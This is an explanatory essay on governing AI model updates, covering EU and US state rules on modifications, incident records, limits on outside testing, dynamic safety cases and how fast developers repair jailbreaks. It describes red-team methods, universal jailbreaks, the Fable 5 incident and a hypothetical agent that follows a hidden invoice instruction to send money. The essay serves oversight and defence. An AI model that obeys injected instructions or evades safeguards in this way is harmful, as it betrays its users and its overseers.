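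According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines also generally presume that a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, but few current modifications are likely to reach that threshold. Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The blog describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities, even with a fairly small dataset.

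Under the Code, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before release. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include further training that materially changes the model, access to new tools, a serious incident, and a development that casts doubt on the earlier tests. The appearance of a much stronger attacker could therefore make a new assessment necessary even if the developer had changed nothing.

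If the developer itself is about to change the model in such a way, it must complete a full assessment before releasing the change, though it can reuse parts of the old assessment that still apply. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses and justifies, for example after a certain time or amount of training.

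Safety retraining doesn't automatically require a new assessment under these rules. If it only makes the model safer, the justification still holds. But a developer has to test for regressions to know that, so the lighter tests matter a lot. The rules also cover filters, because the Code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the model. Loosening a filter that the justification relies on would probably require a new assessment, but adding a filter usually would not.

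Developers must check whether the last report's justification still holds, so they are in effect measuring changes from the last full assessment. The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models mostly does the same. To qualify, a model must be no more capable than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases, and have no known difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. But an exempt model may go through a reduced version of that assessment, and the Code does not clearly prevent it from becoming the reference for the next exempt model. A developer could then make a series of small changes under the exemption without another full assessment.

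The Code's scope is narrow. It requires every developer to assess the risks of help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An injection that makes an agent leak one user's passport number would usually fall outside that scope. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may also show that they comply with the Act in other ways, and enforcement by the Commission starts on 2 August 2026.

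### What three American states require

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so it largely sets its own threshold.

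A weekly safety retraining would probably fall below most companies' thresholds. Changing a filter is even less likely to count, because the law defines a frontier model by its training and doesn't mention the filters around it. But large developers also have to comply with their own frameworks. If a company has promised a filter there, it would have to revise the framework to drop the filter and, if the revision is material, publish its reasons within 30 days.

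The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also uses the phrase "substantially modified" and leaves large developers to explain when a modification is substantial. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make rules. That office might be able to define the phrase more precisely.

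Illinois's SB 315 also requires a report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going further than the California and New York laws because large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

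A compliance audit does not retest the model's safety, and a developer that retrains weekly would release about 52 versions between annual audits. An auditor could still check whether the developer follows its own definition of a substantial modification, including whether it ever adds up small changes.

| Rules | Does a safety retraining count? | Does a filter change count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
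| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Yes, on the same condition, so mainly when it weakens protection |
| California SB 53 | Only if it is substantial by the developer's published criteria | Probably not, unless it breaks a promise in the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, unless the new office defines the term | As in California |
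| Illinois SB 315 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |

The three state laws concern catastrophic risk. California and New York define this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Retraining that made an agent much easier to trick into sending money might therefore require no report, even if millions of people used the agent.

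### Approving changes before they exist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain updates to medical software before the manufacturer makes them. Manufacturers normally need a new review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress gave them an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's guidance for AI software, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the intended changes, explain how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without another application.

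Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software for new brands of scanner. Each new version must detect at least 92% of strokes and clear at least 88% of healthy patients, on scans from three hospitals whose scans the company doesn't use for training. If a version meets both targets, the company can release it. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it needs a new review, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

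The EU AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems that keep learning, such as some used in hiring or medicine. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and it was part of the original assessment.

Abraham and Bucknall mention medical devices, along with aviation and drugs, as industries that already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they don't claim the risks are the same. A change control plan would suit hardening in some ways, because it sets the tests and pass marks before the developer has a new version it is eager to release, but it depends on conditions that attackers can disrupt.

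A company can predict that hospitals will buy new scanners, but it can't list next year's prompt injections. Its plan could therefore cover only the procedure, such as "retrain the model on newly discovered injections", and a regulator would learn much less from that about the resulting change.

Old stroke scans remain useful as test data for years because strokes don't change to avoid detection, although scanners and patients do change. A fixed set of attacks goes out of date much faster, so the plan would have to require new attacks from people who know the current defence.

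A published plan for testing an AI agent could help attackers, just as a detailed changelog could, so the developer would have to give some of the test material only to the regulator or an independent tester. This differs from stroke software, where patients can't exploit a published test plan.

A workable plan for an email agent might allow weekly retraining as long as the agent gets no new tools or permissions. Each version would have to pass the regression suite and stay below a fixed failure rate against fresh attacks. Changes would be measured from the last full evaluation. If outsiders found an attack that worked in more than, say, 20% of attempts, permission to release updates without review would lapse, except for fixes to that attack. The stroke example has no equivalent of this last condition, which is necessary here because a new attack technique can suddenly make the agreed tests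 obsolete.

### Establishing which version caused the harm

Suppose an agent reads an invoice on 3 March and follows a hidden instruction to send $8,000 to a stranger. The user notices on 28 March, after the developer has retrained the agent three times. An expert gives the same invoice to the current agent, which ignores the instruction. This test reveals almost nothing about how the agent behaved on 3 March.

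To find out what happened, an investigator needs:

- the identifiers of the snapshot, filters and system prompt that handled the request, including any fallback model
- the agent's tools and permissions, and any protections that the customer had turned off
- the conversation and the invoice
- the test results for that version and the one before it
- the date on which the developer learned of the attack, and what it did next

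These records can change who should answer for the loss. If the February version blocked this injection and the March version didn't, the developer may have released a regression that it should have caught. If the customer had switched off the confirmation prompt for payments, the customer bears some of the responsibility. If nobody had seen the technique before, the developer and the customer may both have acted reasonably. The thief is to blame in every case but may be impossible to find.

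The developer should also keep the old snapshots for a while, because an investigator may need to repeat the attack many times on both the February and March versions to tell whether there was a regression.

Storing every conversation for years would create a privacy risk. A short record of the configuration that handled each request contains much less personal information, so the developer could keep it longer and save the full conversation only if someone reports harm.

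The Code comes closest to requiring such records. It notes that relevant information may already be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of a serious incident. Developers that follow it have to record the dates, the harm, the model involved and the chain of events, and analyse the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. They keep these records for at least five years, and descriptions of the model's evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. The chapter doesn't require them to keep old weights, and its security rules explicitly allow for deletion.

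The law firm Freshfields notes in *The final general purpose AI code of practice* that developers must also protect their documentation from unintended changes. This matters when a developer keeps editing a system card, because someone investigating an incident needs the version that customers could read that day.

The American incident reports contain less information. In both California and New York, the official form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether internal use of the model was involved. It doesn't have to cover the model's version. Developers must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, so they may report before they know which version was running, though they can amend the report later.

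The $8,000 theft would not qualify as a critical safety incident in either state. New York's law gives injured people no right to sue under it, and it lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. But it preserves other legal remedies, so the user could still bring a claim under contract law, for example. That claim would be hard to prove without records from the developer.

Both state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knows about a serious regression but keeps repeating an old safety result might break this rule. Whether it did could depend on what its test records showed at the time.

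### Contracts that restrict outside testing

An outside expert may also need permission to repeat an attack. Abraham and Bucknall found that Cohere's terms of service forbid customers to use its service for benchmarking. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI place restrictions on using their services to build competing products, which a company could interpret as covering some safety tests. Cohere had the highest percentage on the scorecard, so a developer can publish a lot about its models and still restrict the tests that would check what it published.

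In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a competing-product clause, and Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. A large company can survive losing access, but a small research group might avoid publishing a critical result if it depends on the same account for its other work. After an incident, such a restriction can leave the developer as the only party able to test whether its system was at fault.

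Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in research, auditing or governance. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Those conditions would work for academics, but an expert paid by an injured customer to investigate might not qualify as non-commercial. The safe harbour should cover such experts too.

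The Code already has a limited protection of this kind. Developers give selected independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. Developers can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission, which also keeps those tests useful for later versions. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

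These promises cover only the evaluators that a developer selects under its published criteria, and developers don't have to provide this access for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer. Access to the current model also wouldn't help an investigator whose case depends on a version that the developer has deleted. A rule on access after an incident should therefore cover the version involved and its safeguards, and require the developer to preserve both as soon as it learns of the harm.

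## Safety claims about the updating process

A process claim is a claim that the developer's way of testing, monitoring and repairing the system keeps risk below a given level, whichever version is running. It can therefore still apply after an update, whereas a claim about a particular version no longer applies once the developer replaces that version.

Developers already cite their updating processes as evidence about particular versions of their models. OpenAI, for example, cites its programme of jailbreak testing and remediation as one reason for calling GPT-6 Astra more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is still a claim about Astra, whereas a claim about the process might be that OpenAI blocks every serious jailbreak within a week of hearing about it, in Astra and in its successors.

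### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can directly support each one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in such industries start the safety case during design and keep revising it until they retire the system.

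Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for advanced AI because most focus on the decision to release a model. They argue that an aerospace system is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that its final tests are only part of the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is used only to rubber-stamp a decision.

A dynamic safety case ties its claims to measurements from the system in use, so that a bad measurement forces a revision. The idea comes from *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, which took its example from aviation. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain how this works for self-driving cars. Engineers attach each indicator, a measurement with a threshold, to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement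 crosses the threshold, they must treat the claim as false, find the cause and respond. They may rewrite the argument, update the software, restrict where the cars drive or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road.

For an email agent, part of such a safety case might look like this:

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Required response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injections do not lead to theft | Confirmed thefts | One | Suspend payments and find the cause |
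| The filter stops most injections | Share of planted injections that get past it | 5% | Retrain the filter and repeat the tests that relied on it |
| The team repairs breaks in time | Age of the oldest unrepaired serious break | 7 days | Switch off the affected tool |

The first indicator is lagging because it records harm that has already happened. The other two are leading indicators, which give a warning before harm occurs. Lagging indicators alone are not sufficient under the safety standard that Ratiu and colleagues analyse.

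The links need to be explicit because one change can require many others, which *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls a "ripple effect". For example, if developers replace the filter, they need to recheck every attack success rate measured with the old one. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) also use the measurements to revise the estimate of risk itself. Their example is an aircraft that taxis autonomously.

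A dynamic safety case can still give false assurance, because a claim can be false while its indicator looks normal, and the response to a warning may come too late. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose further indicators to check whether the first ones work, such as an alarm that goes off when a loss occurs without a warning from any leading indicator.

A claim about the updating process also needs limits. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that an AI safety case specify the model versions, uses and capability levels beyond which it no longer holds. For instance, a record of repairing a chatbot's filters would provide little evidence about a new agent that can spend money.

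### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a process claim for a hypothetical AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a threshold *T* to the expected harm. The developer is concerned about novices with less than $30,000, who would need at least two weeks to make a serious attempt.

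The argument turns the red team's effort into an estimate of risk:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get useful answers past the safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker. A separate team measures this by trying to get around the identity checks.
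4. The developer combines and extrapolates the curves to estimate *E*(*r*), the total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards.
5. An "uplift model" converts that delay into expected harm.

The red team attacks a system that changes during the test. The developer collects successful jailbreaks and updates the assistant and its filters every 24 hours, or sooner if a red-teamer gets three requests fulfilled. Without the early updates, a red-teamer could use one jailbreak to get through the whole set of requests in a day, whereas a real novice couldn't benefit from so many answers at once. The resulting curves measure the safeguards and the patching together, so they can support a safety claim about the updating process.

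The uplift model calculates expected harm as

risk = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards delay success. If a novice makes *Q* requests per day, then

*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without them.

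The novice reaches the same chance of success, but takes *E*(*r*) longer to get there. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt. With an unrestricted assistant, half of them continue for the 30 days needed to have a 10% chance of success, so there is an average of one success a year. If the safeguards add 90 days and only one person in 20 would continue for 120, the average falls to 0.1. If there would have been 0.04 successes a year without any assistant, the uplift is 0.06 successes a year, which the developer multiplies by the damage from each success.

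Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes, for example, that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Its advantage is that critics can dispute a particular number, such as how many people would continue an attempt for 120 days.

Outsiders can also estimate the cost of evading safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of harmful requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That is a strong result, but the novices in the example safety case may have up to twice as much to spend.

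### When a new attack appears after release

The hypothetical developer keeps the red team working after release. Red-teamers may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice could. If their results suggest that risk will exceed *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a worst case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk does not jump on the first day, because people still need weeks or months to complete an attempt. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and a month could be far too long under different parameters.

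The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. A jailbreak that spread widely on social media could lead more people to try, and the risk would then pass the threshold sooner. Clymer and colleagues also leave open what to do about harms that an attacker could cause within days.

The written safety case cites the developer's policy of responding within a month as evidence that it will do so. A record of past repairs would be much better evidence. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release, and the developer could publish how long those drills took.

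### How fast developers can repair safeguards

In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They used six attack strategies against GPT-4o and two smaller open models. A filter checked each prompt before it reached the model.

The researchers gave each of five defences a few successful jailbreaks per strategy. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks for each strategy, a step they call proliferation. The best defence retrained a filter on these attacks and on harmless prompts. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of variants kept out of training, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, by a factor of more than 15.

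The retrained filter let through an average of 12% of attacks across both groups without proliferation, and about 1.3% with it. The filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

The results are encouraging, but the researchers prepared the variants in advance, so they did not test the new filter against adaptive attackers. The experiment also started after the developer had an example, so it did not measure how long a company would take to notice an attack, build a fix and release it.

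Most public evidence on those delays in deployed systems comes from individual cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the best documented one. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

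The model was offline for 19 days, but the public could have used the technique on it for at most three. Switching a system off ends the exposure long before a repair is ready, but it seriously disrupts the system's users. The 19 days also included talks with the government, so they don't measure how long the classifier took to build. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

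A repair can also be hard for outsiders to confirm. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

Some jailbreak reports get no substantive response. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. They say that policymakers and the public can't see how quickly companies respond, partly because bug bounties often require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements.

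Ordinary software has much better records of repair times. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 reports handled by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes vulnerabilities on to software makers. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Google's Chrome browser was faster, at 36 to 45 days in 2026 for reports from outsiders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that Linux distributions took a median of one day to ship a fix, measured from when the vulnerability became public. A developer that publishes repair times must therefore specify the point from which it measures them.

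A fast repair may also need slower follow-up work. Anthropic took several weeks to rewrite the rules of Fable 5's biology classifier and retrain it to allow more harmless uses.

### A model of repair time

Suppose people find serious breaks in a system's defences at an average rate *r*, and each break stays open for an average time *t*. At any moment, there are on average *rt* open breaks. If the breaks arrive at random, the number of open ones follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of zero is *e*^(−*rt*). The share of time with at least one open break is therefore

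1 − *e*^(−*rt*).

With two breaks a month and three days to repair each, *rt* is 0.2 and the share is about 18%. Halving either the repair time or the number of breaks reduces the share to about 10%, because it depends only on their product.

| Serious breaks per month | Open for 1 day each | Open for 3 days each | Open for 30 days each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 39% |
| 2 | 6% | 18% | 86% |
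| 8 | 23% | 55% | Over 99% |

The result depends on which breaks count as serious. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for cyber jailbreaks, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest level. The number of serious breaks could therefore fall because rival models had caught up, even if the system's defences were no better.

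The formula assumes that breaks arrive independently and at a steady rate, but a new technique or a new release may produce several in the same week. If the two breaks each month always arrived together and took three days to repair, a break would be open about 10% of the time instead of 18%, but attackers would have two to choose from. Attackers can also save an attack for a holiday, when repairs are slow, so the share of attacks that find an open break may be much higher than the share of time that a break is open.

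**Independent repairs.** The formula also assumes that working on one break never delays another. Suppose a single team repairs breaks one at a time, taking three days each on average, with the random variation assumed in standard queueing models. With two breaks a month, each stays open for 3.75 days on average. With eight a month, the average is 15 days, and at ten the backlog grows without limit. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) raises the same concern about AI that finds vulnerabilities faster than organisations can deal with them.

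Repairing one break can also remove others or create new ones. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares repairs that block one attack with repairs that block every attack using the same weakness. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks and testers find one at random each day, sometimes one they have already seen. If each repair blocks only the attack found, blocking all 100 takes about 519 days on average. If the attacks fall into ten groups of ten and each repair blocks a whole group, blocking all 100 takes about 29 days on average.

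Repairs can also introduce new breaks, which increase the share of time with an open break. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), 15–22% of the repairs that AI models made to insecure code introduced at least one new weakness. Retraining a model is a different kind of repair, but if a fifth of retraining repairs also introduced a new break, two breaks a month would become 2.5, and that share would rise from 18% to 22%.

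**The assumption that the developer notices every break** is the least realistic. If attackers use each break for 30 days before the developer notices it, and the repair takes three more, each break is open for 33 days. With two breaks a month, the system has an open break 89% of the time, although the developer would calculate 18% from its own records. Breaks that nobody at the company ever notices don't appear in those records.

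### Arguments for and against process claims

Claims about the updating process fit how security usually works. Browser makers repair the vulnerabilities that people report, but they don't promise that their software has none. Since OpenAI doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely, a claim about its repairs could be more honest than a claim that its agent is safe.

Evidence about a process can also remain relevant after an update. A developer that has repaired 50 breaks over two years has 50 measured repair times, even if no version lasted longer than a month. But processes also change, and a new base model, a smaller safety team or a new kind of attacker could make the old repair times a poor guide to future ones.

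A good process can still release a weak version. Anthropic's general record of improvement was little help to customers during the eight weeks when Opus 4.8 was its latest Opus model. A developer can reduce this problem by requiring every version to pass a fixed test before release. Its claim about the process then includes a claim about each version, so it still has to test them all.

Undetected breaks are a harder problem because, under the model of repair time, a company that cut its monitoring would record fewer breaks and appear safer. An outside team could check for this by trying a few attacks on the live system, with permission but without warning the people who monitor it, and measuring how many attacks those people notice and how soon. The results would be most reliable for attacks that resemble the ones the team used.

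Outsiders also can't verify a process that takes place inside a company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves and have a reason to grade them low. They propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them, coordinate repairs and publish the time to fix for each model. Researchers can already measure the time to fix for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 themselves, by recording when they report an attack and testing when it stops working. Anthropic lets anyone report these jailbreaks without a non-disclosure agreement and allows researchers to publish once they have agreed the timing.

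Repairing a system after the first successful attack is too late if the harm can't be undone. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer could cause substantial harm. Faster repairs can protect later victims, but protecting the first victim requires a defence that works before the attack happens.

A process claim that takes these objections into account might read like this, with invented figures:

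> We release a version of the email agent only if it fails in fewer than 5% of fresh scenarios. From January to June 2026, we received 31 reports of serious attacks. We blocked half within two days of the report and 90% within nine. We count an attack as blocked when 20 new variants of it have failed. An outside team used 12 attacks on the live system without warning our monitoring staff, who noticed eight, after a median of six days. If we have not blocked a serious attack within 14 days, we switch off payments until we have. This claim does not cover new tools or permissions.

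The four missed attacks are the most useful part of this claim because they show that the repair times cover only some of the breaks. A developer that published only its repair times would hide this.

### Which harms suit which claim

The choice between the two kinds of claim depends on how quickly a break leads to harm and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Harm | Time from break to harm | Suitable claim |
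| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent wastes time or answers in the wrong language | Seconds, but easy to correct | Process |
| A novice gets help with a dangerous project | Weeks or months | Process, if detection and repair are faster than the project |
| An agent sends money to a thief | Seconds, and sometimes reversible | Both |
| An agent leaks private data or deletes the only copy of a file | Seconds, and permanent | Version, with limits outside the model |

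As an exception to the second row, a novice may get enough help from a series of jailbreaks, even if each works for only a few days. Clymer and colleagues account for this by counting all the requests a person gets past the safeguards over time. A developer that reports only its average repair time would miss this risk.

The right claim also depends on who relies on it. A bank that insures thousands of customers against stolen payments can use a process claim, because it cares about total losses over a year. A customer who is about to give an agent access to medical records needs to know how well the current version resists attack. The developer could also use ordinary software that the model cannot override to make the agent ask for approval before it sends any record to a new address. This protection would still apply after retraining, even when an injection gets past the model.
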